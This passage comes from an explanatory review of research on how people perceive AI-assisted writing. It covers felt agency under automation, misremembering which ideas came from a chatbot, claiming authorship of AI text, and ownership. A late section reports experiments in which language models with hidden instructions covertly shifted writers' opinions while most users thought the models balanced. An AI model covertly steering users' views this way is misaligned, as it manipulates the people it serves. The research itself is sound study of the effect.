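A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay before it appeared. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. With each further step of automation, the ratings fell and the delay seemed longer. Unlike in the pointing task, participants felt less in control as soon as the computer gave any extra help.

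The first three conditions all ended with the same button press, so the presence or absence of a movement can't explain the differences among them. What happened before the press must have mattered, perhaps because choosing a heading contributes to the feeling of having caused the manoeuvre. The two measures were also closely related within individual participants, with an average correlation of −0.84. But each correlation rested on only four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, automation made no significant difference to the time estimates.

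Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested a smaller degree of computer involvement. They divided 180 people into three groups. One group produced a tone by pressing a key whenever they liked, another pressed the key after an alert from the computer, and for the third the computer produced the tone. Participants then reproduced the delay before the tone, which ranged from 1.25 to 2.25 seconds, while remembering either two or eight letters.

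On average, people who pressed freely reproduced the delay as 29 milliseconds too short, those who waited for an alert made it 31 milliseconds too long, and those who only listened made it 84 milliseconds too long. Zanatto and colleagues interpret the alerted group's result as residual agency, meaning that some feeling of control remains when a machine prompts the action. That feeling seems fragile, because the alerted group's average error was 2 milliseconds with two letters to remember and 61 with eight. The number of letters made no significant difference in the other groups. But nobody in the study rated their control, so the alerted group's result may reflect a feature of time perception that the participants would not have described as control.

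The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people who ordered others to perform an action felt less sense of agency than when they acted themselves. Those who obeyed also felt less than when they could choose freely. Prompting a chatbot is a much milder kind of command, but it also leaves the user relying on something else to produce the result.

### A partner who could have acted

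In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), people felt less in control when they had a machine partner, even in trials where it did nothing. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if nobody stopped it. In some blocks they worked alone. In others they believed that a virtual partner called Bobby, shown as a smiling face, could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that acted only when the circle was already large, and only in 30 percent of trials.

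The researchers analysed only trials in which the participant had pressed the key. A message confirmed who had acted, and participants then reproduced the delay between the tone that accompanied their key press and the circle's change of colour. The table gives the reproduced delay as a percentage of the true delay. A figure below 100 percent means the reproduced delay was too short, and lower figures mean stronger binding.

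| Condition | Rated control, 1–100 | Reproduced delay as share of true delay |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, alone | 68.7 | 98% |
| Experiment 1, Bobby could act | 63.5 | 91% |
| Experiment 2, alone | 71.6 | 89% |
| Experiment 2, Bobby only watched | 69.7 | 87% |
| Experiment 2, Bobby could act | 62.0 | 84% |

In both experiments, with 123 and 102 participants, people rated their control lower when their partner, Bobby, could act, yet binding was stronger. Le and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to shared responsibility, since having to consider what the partner might do makes people's own decisions harder. They attribute the stronger binding to choice, since participants who could have left the job to Bobby chose to act anyway.

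The ratings support their account better than the binding does. Participants felt less control when Bobby could act than when Bobby only watched, so a smiling face on the screen was not enough to reduce felt control. Binding did not differ significantly between those two conditions, so it is unclear whether binding depended on Bobby's ability to act. The fall in ratings could also come from the trials left out of the analysis. Because Bobby stepped in late, these would tend to be trials in which the participant was waiting for the circle to grow large. The remaining key presses may have come earlier and lost more points, and people may feel less control over a worse result.

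Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency*, used devices that transmit force to link people's button presses to a partner's. On average, intentional binding did not differ significantly whether people acted alone, with another person or with a computer. Within human pairs, people who reported more agency also showed stronger binding, and this matched who led and who followed in the movements. No such relationship appeared when the partner was a simple computer program. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the movement and its effects.

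Their result conflicts with the stronger binding that Le and colleagues found, although the two tasks differ a great deal, partly because Bobby never touched anyone's hand. Neither experiment supports using binding in place of ratings when someone works with a machine, because the two measures moved in opposite directions in one experiment and were unrelated in the other.

### Expecting to do better because of an AI

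Someone who believes that an AI is helping may feel less in control and still expect a better result. Thomas Kosch and colleagues tested these expectations in two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023). Participants solved word puzzles, in some cases believing that an AI was adapting the task to them. No AI was involved, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. People who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and that belief persisted after the task. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this doesn't show that the expectations helped, because good puzzle solvers may have expected to do well.

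In a related experiment from the same year, Steeven Villa, Kosch and colleagues told people that inaudible sounds would improve their thinking during a card game, but played no sounds (*The placebo effect of human augmentation*). Players believed afterwards that the system had improved their performance, and those who expected more from it took more risks. Telling people to expect little may not remove the effect. In a 2024 study by Kloft, Welsch, Kosch and Villa, participants had high expectations of a non-existent AI even after hearing that it would make them worse at telling letters apart.

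These studies measure expected and perceived performance, which can change without any change in felt control. Participants who credit the sham AI with a puzzle they solved alone are also making the opposite mistake to the children in the magic game. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) analysed brain recordings from 27 people who played the card game with and without supposed AI help, and found differences in two frequency bands, alpha and beta. They propose these differences as a continuous measure of perceived agency, but both bands also vary with attention and effort, either of which could change when people think an AI is assisting them.

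### Claiming the machine's part or disowning one's own

Participants in Ueda and colleagues' study felt more in control with moderate help, while those in Berberian and colleagues' study felt less in control with each increase in automation. One difference is that Ueda's joystick users didn't know they were being helped. That can't fully explain the results, because Wen and colleagues found the increase even after telling participants about the assistance. Better performance can't fully explain them either, because the joystick users felt less in control under full automation, when the cursor tracked best.

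A better explanation is that people feel in control when they succeed and can see a connection between their actions and the result. They experience a machine's contribution as their own when they keep acting towards a goal, their actions still affect the result, and the machine works towards the same goal. They lose the feeling of control when the machine visibly makes the choice, when they only approve or watch, or when another agent could have done the job. This is an inference across different tasks, and no single experiment varied all these conditions.

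When Maria starts a sentence and accepts a language model's ending that is close to the one she had in mind, she is like the joystick users and will probably feel that she steered the whole sentence. When she asks a chatbot for a draft and approves it, she is more like the participants who pressed a button to carry out the computer's heading. Editing the draft would give her back some of the choices, and probably some of the feeling of control. If the experiment with Bobby carries over to writing, she may also feel less in control of the recommendation she wrote herself, just because the chatbot could have written it.

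## Remembering which ideas and sentences came from the AI

When her director asks whose idea the hardship fund was, Maria may remember the idea well and still not know where it came from. People infer the source of a memory when somebody asks, because memories aren't stored with their sources labeled. They can wrongly credit themselves or the chatbot.

### How people infer where a memory came from

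The psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues described this inference in 1993 in their source monitoring framework, which holds that people judge the source of a memory by its qualities. In the research thesaurus Loterre's summary, people attribute a memory to an outside event if it is rich in detail about sensations, time, place and feelings, and to their own imagination if it contains more traces of mental work. Maria will credit the chatbot if she can picture the hardship fund appearing third in a list on her screen, and herself if she remembers going through the charity's budget and giving up on a loan scheme first.

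Two weeks after writing a draft with an AI, Maria may not remember the details that would show which ideas were hers. People then fall back on weaker signs, such as how familiar an idea seems or how easily it comes to mind (psychologists call this ease fluency). But an idea can come to mind easily either because Maria worked hard on it or because she reread it five times in the draft. The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples of source errors, including telling a joke to the person you heard it from.

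Chatbots may make these errors more likely. Zindulka and colleagues point out that a chatbot's suggestions fit the user's context and that the user can edit them immediately, often in the same document as their own sentences. Language models also produce text that is easy to read, and people can mistake that ease for a sign that they wrote the text themselves.

### Taking someone else's idea for one's own

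Psychologists use the term cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, for remembering another person's idea and believing it is one's own. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested it in the laboratory in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category, such as kinds of bird. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and finally to think of new ones that nobody had named. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes a book by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, which reports that 75 percent of the students gave at least one of another student's examples as their own and 70 percent gave at least one old example as new. These errors were a much smaller share of all answers, about 3 to 9 percent.

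Even those figures may be too high. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, note that Brown and Murphy required students to recall as many examples as they had produced. A student who could remember only three of four still had to write down a fourth, and may have known it was somebody else's. Later experiments let people leave blanks and still found cryptomnesia. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of this research, concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible explanation.

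People can also unknowingly plagiarise a computer. In Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in letter puzzles, and later plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. The task was also different, so the computer may not explain the higher rate.

People who use a chatbot usually do something with its ideas, and a series of experiments at the University of Plymouth suggests that this strongly affects how well they remember whose ideas they were. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four students think up unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Straight afterwards, the students wrote down three improvements to each idea in one set, pictured the ideas in another set, and did nothing with the rest. A week later they tried to recall their own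 ideas and were told not to guess.

Each student had heard 12 ideas from other people in each of these conditions. The 27 students who finished the experiment claimed an average of 0.26 ideas they had left alone, 0.50 they had pictured and about 1.36 they had improved. In a second experiment, about university life and the city centre, the averages were 0.62, 0.66 and 1.59. It made no difference whether students had improved an idea for themselves or for someone over 65, so they were not claiming ideas just because they had fitted them to their own lives.

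Perfect and Stark propose that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as having one, so students who later find traces of that work in memory take them as evidence that the idea was theirs. Earlier experiments from the same group support this. People who pictured an idea that somebody else had improved did not claim it more often, which suggests that the effort matters and not the richer content. People also did not claim an idea more often when they were told that judges had rated it highly. Offering money for avoiding the error did not eliminate the effect.

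People also mistakenly credit others with their own ideas. Most experiments could not detect this, because they asked people to recall only their own ideas. Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs and later recall either their own ideas or their partner's. Participants credited their partner with their own ideas more often than they claimed their partner's. Hollins and colleagues also describe an experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones in which people gave away more ideas than they took, unless they had improved the ideas before the memory test, in which case they took more than they gave away.

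People who write up a chatbot's idea do much the same work as Perfect and Stark's students did when they improved an idea, so they should tend to remember it later as their own. If they have the idea themselves and let the chatbot write it up, the chatbot does that work, and they might later remember the idea as the chatbot's.

### The test with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues' experiment with 184 participants covered both ideas and sentences. Participants entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each of eight problems, then wrote a sentence for each of the 40 ideas. The chatbot was available for the ideas on every other problem and for every other sentence. When it was available, participants had to paste its text into the answer field and could edit it only by deleting words. Otherwise, they had to type their answers.

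In the memory test about six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences and 20 unfamiliar ones, but not the original keywords. They answered the questions about sources only for items they remembered working on. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

Participants recognised 87 percent of their sentences, but also claimed to recognise about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen. Recognition was worst when the chatbot had helped with both steps. The table shows how often participants named the right source for items they recognised, as estimated by a statistical model that allows for differences between people.

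| Idea | Sentence | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written up an idea from the chatbot in their own words, they claimed the idea as their own 62 percent of the time, so they did worse than chance. The Plymouth experiments would lead one to expect this. When the chatbot had written up a participant's idea, the participant said the idea was not theirs 36 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when no AI was involved.

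Zindulka and colleagues conclude that people remember sources better when they do both steps in the same way, and they suggest that users who have to rely on memory should do a task either entirely alone or entirely with AI. But the study could have produced similar figures even if consistency didn't help memory. Suppose someone can't remember where any of the ideas came from, and gives the same answer for each idea as for its sentence. At the study's accuracy for sentences, this person would correctly attribute 91.5 percent of ideas when they did both steps alone and 89.2 percent when they did both with AI. They would correctly attribute only 21 percent of the chatbot's ideas that they wrote up, and 20 percent of their own ideas that the chatbot wrote up.

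The participants did much better than that with their own ideas, at 64.0 percent, so they must have remembered something about having them. They did only somewhat better with the chatbot's ideas, at 37.7 percent. Many of them probably judged the idea by the sentence, since they saw only the sentence. If so, people who work in a consistent way answer correctly more often without remembering what happened any better.

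### Why 95 percent lower odds is not 95 percent lower accuracy

The study's headline result is that the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95 percent lower when the idea came from the AI and the participant wrote it up. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

- both steps alone: 0.924 / 0.076 = 12.2
- AI's idea, own sentence: 0.377 / 0.623 = 0.61

The second figure is about 5 percent of the first, which is where the 95 percent comes from. Accuracy itself fell by 55 percentage points, or about 59 percent of its starting value. That is a large fall, but a 95 percent drop would have left participants correct on fewer than 5 percent of the ideas.

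Readers who mistake odds for accuracy will overestimate changes when accuracy is high. If a person's accuracy fell from 99 to 83 percent, for example, their odds of being correct would fall by 95 percent. For sentences, the study reports that the odds of naming the right source were 65 and 63 percent lower when people used AI for only one of the two steps, but they still named the right source about 80 percent of the time.

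### Separating memory from guesswork

A correct answer can come from memory or from a lucky guess. To separate the two, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps and estimates a probability for each step. Once a person has recognised an item, they either remember its source, with probability *s*, or have to guess. When they guess, they say "AI" with probability *β*. The chance of a correct answer is then

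own idea: *s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *β*)

AI's idea: *s* + (1 − *s*) × *β*

For ideas, the average estimates were *s* = 0.39 and *β* = 0.43. At these values, out of 100 of their own ideas that they recognised, participants would remember the source of 39 and guess for the other 61. They would guess "mine" for about 35 of those, for a total of 74 correct. Out of 100 recognised ideas from the AI, they would again remember the source of 39 and would correctly guess "AI" for about 26, for a total of 65 correct. People who are unsure are therefore slightly more likely to claim an idea than to attribute it to the AI.

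When participants were unsure who wrote a sentence, they leaned toward attributing it to the AI. The estimates were *s* = 0.62 and *β* = 0.60, which gives 77 percent correct for their own sentences and 85 percent for the AI's. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea resembles a thought and so seems like one's own, while a smooth, complete sentence seems like a chatbot's. An unsure user may therefore claim the chatbot's idea and attribute their own wording to the chatbot in the same answer. Participants probably remembered the source of sentences better than the source of ideas partly because they saw the sentences again but had to reconstruct the ideas from them.

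The model uses the same values of *s* and *β* for all ideas, regardless of how people produced them. It can show that people remembered the sources of sentences better than those of ideas, but not that AI use weakened their memory. It also predicts 65 percent accuracy for the AI's ideas overall, but accuracy was only 37.7 percent for the AI's ideas that participants wrote up themselves. At least two explanations fit the lower figure. People may have remembered almost nothing about the source of these ideas and guessed "AI" 38 percent of the time, close to the usual rate. Or they may have remembered the source about as often as usual and guessed "mine" nearly every time they didn't remember.

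Zindulka and colleagues also report that the model reproduced the average number of each kind of answer well, but not how the answers varied together. They had first tried to model ideas and sentences jointly, but gave this up because a participant's two answers about the same item were too closely related. This would be expected if people often judged the source of the idea by the sentence. The values of *s* and *β* are best read as rough averages over very different situations.

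### Confidence in the wrong source

Users could protect themselves from these errors if they noticed when they were unsure. Participants rated their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100, so the study can show whether they were more confident when they were right. For the source of ideas:

| Idea | Sentence | Average confidence | Right answers minus wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 85.2 | 10.6 points |
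| With AI | Alone | 80.0 | 0.8 points |
| Alone | With AI | 80.3 | 1.7 points |
| With AI | With AI | 78.9 | 5.0 points |

In the two mixed cases, people's confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. People who had written up the AI's ideas were about as sure when they wrongly claimed an idea as their own as when they correctly credited the AI. On average, they were 5 points less confident than people who had worked alone, but 55 points less accurate.

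These ratings also help decide between the two explanations of the 37.7 percent. If people had remembered the source of 39 percent of these ideas and guessed the rest, they should have been more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, because most of the correct answers would have come from memory. They weren't, so they probably remembered very little. They may even have been misled, since they could later mistake the effort of writing the sentence for the effort of having the idea.

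For sentences, people were 5 to 11 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, in both mixed and consistent cases. An earlier study, *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia* (Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre, 2003), found something between these results. People were less confident in plagiarised answers than in correct ones, but still rated many plagiarised answers as highly certain.

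At the end, participants estimated what percentage of sources they had identified correctly. Their estimates averaged 1.12 times their actual scores for ideas (about 67 percent for a score of 60 percent) and 1.06 times for sentences. The true overestimation may be smaller, because the scores counted forgotten items as errors and correct rejections of unseen sentences as successes, while the question asked only how many ideas or sentences participants had assigned to the right source. Estimates for ideas were also almost unrelated to scores.

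### From the experiment to ordinary use

Participants could not retype or rephrase the chatbot's text, which ordinary users do all the time. On the source monitoring account, this restriction probably helped them remember which text was theirs, because pasting and typing leave different memories. Someone who reworks a chatbot's paragraph until half the words are new has fewer cues for telling the two sources apart. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports three experiments in which perceptual similarity, distraction and the context of recall all affected how readily people mistook others' responses for their own. All three could make this mistake more likely for someone who edits AI text in a busy office.

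The short texts probably made the task harder. Participants produced 40 ideas of about three words each in a little over an hour, on assigned problems, and few people would remember much about any single idea. Maria, by contrast, spent days on one report and cared about its recommendations. Six participants mentioned that they found it easier to place ideas on subjects they already knew about. On the other hand, while producing ideas, participants had the chatbot either for a whole problem or not at all. They could have gotten every idea right by remembering which four of the eight problems they had worked on with AI, but they still did badly.

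The participants all came from the online platform Prolific, lived in the United States or Britain, and received £23. Three quarters used AI tools at least several times a week, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the errors. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 that newer models have surpassed. This could matter because 58 percent of participants mentioned using style, such as tone, length or American spelling, as a clue. A model that imitates its user's style better would remove that clue.

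Because participants also used style as a cue, it is unclear how much the sentence results reflect memory. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people usually detect AI-written text with only 50 to 55 percent accuracy, while participants in their study identified the source of 79 to 92 percent of sentences. But detection studies don't normally ask people to compare the AI's text with their own. Someone who never writes "resilient infrastructure" can tell that a sentence containing it isn't theirs without remembering anything.

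The experiment didn't test people working with a human partner either. It found that people make more source errors after working with a chatbot than after working alone, but the Plymouth experiments showed that people working with each other also make source errors in both directions. These results don't establish whether Maria would have remembered better if she had drafted the report with a colleague.

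People who only read a chatbot's answers may remember even less about the source. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mock screenshots of six websites, three written by AI and three by humans. In a surprise test soon afterwards, participants recognised the statements well. But when they had forgotten the exact website, the estimated probability that they remembered whether a human or an AI had written the statement was 0.12 for the human-written sites and zero for the AI-written ones. They had also forgotten nearly all of the individual websites, so they may not have paid attention to the sources at all. Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up that makes the sources more noticeable.

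Schools, journals and courts increasingly ask people to declare how they used AI, sometimes months later. An honest person can get such a declaration wrong, whether or not they felt like the owner of the text when they wrote it. A press release from the University of Bayreuth, where Zindulka works, calls it unrealistic to expect students to disclose details of AI use from memory, and recommends documenting the work from the start. Maria could do this by saving her chats or using a writing tool that marks the AI's contributions. The log would show her director who first typed the words "hardship fund", but not whether Maria had thought of the fund before the chatbot mentioned it.

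## Feeling like the owner and claiming to be the author of AI-assisted text

People also leave an AI out of the credits when they clearly remember its part. Maria had worked with the chatbot the same day she put only her own name on the cover. In experiments, the name people put on a text depends only loosely on whether they feel it is theirs.

### Signing a postcard that an AI wrote

In July 2022, Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine that they were visiting New York and to publish postcards to a friend on a blog-style website. Each participant produced four postcards:

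- They wrote one without help.
- They edited one by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and could change up to 30 words.
- They chose one of three that GPT-3 had written.
- They received one from GPT-3 and could not change it.

Participants then used a slider from "me" to "AI" to say who had controlled the content and who the text should belong to. The website's upload form had an empty field for the author. Most participants said the AI-written postcards should belong to the AI, but for each kind only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI Ghostwriter Effect.

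Participants who didn't disclose the AI's part did so knowingly. They had just clicked a button to generate the postcard, and their slider ratings show that they knew who had written it. Some stayed silent because they regarded the AI as a tool for saying what the writer wants to say, and one expected friends to take offence at a sender who couldn't be bothered to write. Seventeen of the 30 thought that disclosure should not be compulsory. The other 13 mostly cited ethics and transparency, and one said that hiding the AI's part felt a bit like cheating.

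People felt more in control when they could edit a postcard than when they could only choose or receive one. But their ownership ratings did not differ significantly among these three AI methods, and all three were well below the rating for postcards they had written themselves. Ten points more felt control on the 100-point slider went with only about two points more ownership. Thirty words of edits is a small change to a text of 100 to 200 words, so heavier editing might have had a clearer effect. Also, people asked to whom a text *should* belong may judge what is fair as well as report what they feel.

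In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues compared an AI ghostwriter with a human one. They gave 96 people two postcards, both written by GPT-3, but attributed one to an AI and the other to a person called Sasha. Participants picked the author from a menu that included the AI, Sasha and their own name. They felt slightly more ownership of the postcard they believed an AI had written. Seventy-one named the AI as an author, and 79 named Sasha.

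The paper reports this difference in crediting as highly significant, with a test statistic of 31.9, but the counts can't produce that figure. The test (McNemar's) squares the difference between the two totals, which is 8, and divides the result, 64, by the number of people who credited only one of the ghostwriters. At least 8 people must have done so, so the statistic can't exceed 8. People may well credit a human ghostwriter more readily than an AI, but this study is weaker evidence for that than it appears.

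The design of the form seems to have mattered more. About a fifth of participants credited the AI when the author field was empty, and about three quarters did when a menu listed the AI as an option. The two studies differed in other ways too, but many people in the first may have filled in the author field as they would on any website. With the menu, participants' feeling of ownership correlated only weakly with leaving the AI out (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlation was similar for the human ghostwriter (0.26).

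### What makes a text feel like one's own

Writers feel more ownership when they have to add the AI's words to the text themselves. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) cites an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues in which people felt more ownership when they accepted suggestions by hand than when the system inserted them automatically. It also cites a study by Li and colleagues, whose participants felt less ownership when the AI wrote and they edited, yet would give up some of their pay to have its help. Dhillon and colleagues found that suggestions of whole paragraphs reduced ownership more than single sentences did, according to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025).

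The evidence on whether personalising AI text increases users' sense of ownership is mixed. Draxler and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the writing of half of their first 30 participants and pretended to do so for the other half. They found no difference in ownership between the groups. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI assistance lowered ownership ratings by 1.03 and 0.85 points, and personalisation restored 0.43 points. With 15 people in each group, Draxler and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

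Joshi and Vogel's 2024 paper tested how the length of a prompt affects users' sense of ownership over the resulting text. Thirty-one people produced stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. They wrote one story entirely themselves. For the others, they wrote a prompt of a set length, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo turned it into a story. After each story they answered four questions about ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 34 other people, used longer prompts.

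| What the participant wrote | Ownership, experiment 1 | Ownership, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | – |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | – |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| Prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.70 |
| Prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

People felt less ownership of a story that AI generated from their three-word prompt than of one they had written alone. Prompts of 50 to 100 words closed almost half of that gap, and prompts as long as the story closed about 62 percent. Longer prompts brought no further gain, and people who wrote them still felt less ownership than when they had written alone.

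### Does effort earn ownership?

Longer prompts take more effort, and in the first experiment people who reported more effort also reported more ownership, with a correlation of 0.66. Longer prompts also contribute more to the story. Most of them included plot details, and the story's similarity in meaning to the prompt rose from 0.27 for three-word prompts to 0.59 for prompts of 150 or more words, on a scale where 1 means identical. Ownership was at least as closely related to this similarity (0.75) as to effort, so the feeling partly reflects what users contributed to the text, not just how hard they worked.

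Effort alone can't explain the ownership scores. In the first experiment, participants rated writing the longest prompts about as effortful as writing the whole story themselves (3.94 against 4.35 out of 7, not a significant difference). Yet they felt 1.7 points less ownership of the story when they used those prompts, presumably because the final wording wasn't theirs.

Joshi and Vogel's follow-up came closer to separating effort from contribution. Twenty-nine people generated stories with three versions of a chat window. One had an ordinary button. In the other two, anyone whose prompt was under 150 words had to hold the button down for up to a minute, or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, to send it. Both obstacles led to longer prompts and a stronger feeling of ownership, but everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the increase. In a second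 experiment, with 30 people, the chat window also displayed AI-generated ideas for expanding the prompt. Prompts grew longer still, but the feeling of ownership did not increase further. Writing a longer prompt apparently adds little to that feeling when the AI has suggested what to add.

A cleaner test would keep the prompt the same and vary only the effort. If people who pumped a slider 200 times felt more ownership of the same story than people who clicked once, effort would be creating a feeling that nothing in the text justified. Neither paper includes this comparison. But effort can mislead people later, since those who have worked on someone else's idea tend to remember it as their own.

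### Essays that their writers could not quote

The best-known findings on ownership come from a small study of brain activity, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). In each of three sessions, 54 people wrote 20-minute essays, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine, and 18 with no tools. After each session, an interviewer asked them to quote a sentence from their essay without looking, and asked those who had used a tool how much of the essay was theirs. The table shows how many people in each group claimed full ownership and how many quoted a sentence correctly.

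| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1: full ownership | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Session 1: correct quotation | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Session 2: full ownership | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Session 2: correct quotation | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Session 3: full ownership | 12 | 17 | 18 |
| Session 3: correct quotation | 12 | 16 | 16 |

Kosmyna and colleagues describe the ChatGPT group's sense of ownership as low, and it was lower than among people who wrote unaided. But in every session, at least half of the ChatGPT users claimed the whole essay as their own. In the first session, they did so more often than people who used a search engine, although three ChatGPT users said that none of the essay was theirs, which nobody in the other groups said.

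The complete failure to quote also lasted only one session. From the second session on, participants knew they would be asked to quote, and most of the ChatGPT users could. They had apparently failed the first time because they weren't paying attention to the wording, not because they couldn't remember it. Being unable to quote a sentence is also poor evidence that someone doesn't know the argument or believe it.

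Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that such a design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They point out that only 18 people returned for the fourth session, in which the groups switched tools, and that the original paper contradicts itself about which group then quoted better. It is also unclear how the researchers matched spoken quotations to the essays, and ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and so harder to memorise.

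Their most important objection for the study of ownership is that someone who says half of the essay was ChatGPT's may be accurately describing who wrote what, rather than reporting a weakened feeling of agency. If so, the low answers are not a sign of distortion. The participants to check are those who claimed the whole essay. Some may have been right, since several participants used ChatGPT only to translate or correct grammar, but others may have pasted in paragraphs. Researchers would need their chat logs to tell the two groups apart.

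### Taking on an opinion along with the words

A writer can also keep track of every sentence the AI supplied and still not notice its influence on what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it.

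Both assisted groups were about twice as likely as the control group to argue their assistant's side in a given sentence. On average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so they had not simply let the assistant write for them. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction.

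Few writers noticed that the model's suggestions were slanted. Independent raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side. Yet more than half of the writers who disagreed with the model called these one-sided suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 30 percent noticed the slant. Among writers who agreed with the model, 10 percent noticed it.

It is harder to show that writers were wrong about whether the model had influenced them. About 20 percent of those who disagreed with the model, and 34 percent of those who agreed with it, said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. The experiment shows that the model changed opinions in the group, but not whose. A 10-point difference in survey answers could arise if one writer in ten changed sides and the rest kept their opinions, so many who denied any influence may have been right.

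Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in all, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education with an autocomplete tool that favoured it. Their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared in the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete tool, so new information is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

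The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so it could track how each person's opinions changed. People wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The control group's opinions did not change, but people with a biased assistant moved towards its position. Most of them again considered the AI balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

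The experiments don't establish why opinions shift. Williams-Ceci mentions three possibilities: people may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that writers stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones on the screen, which would fit the third possibility. This change would also help explain why people who accept no suggestions are affected, since they still spend their time on the AI's points.

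Writers who change their minds while writing with an AI are mistaken if they believe they reached the new opinion unaided, or by weighing a fair selection of arguments. The change is not a mistake in itself, since the writer really does hold the new opinion after the task and some of the AI's arguments may have been good. Nobody yet knows how long the opinions last, because both experiments measured them shortly after the writing.

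These assistants had instructions to be biased, but people also adopt text that changes their message when they use ordinary chatbots. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version based on the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, mostly in small ways. In 63 percent of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

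Readers who didn't know which version they were reading rated the writers of the AI paragraphs as more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident by 7.8. Most writers had said that they did not want to appear more extreme. Here too, warning people about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it, according to a follow-up with 669 new writers. However, the study measures distortion by comparing the AI's paragraph with the writer's own, and someone who struggles to put a strong opinion into words may be right that the AI expressed it better.

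### Whether directing and selecting is authorship

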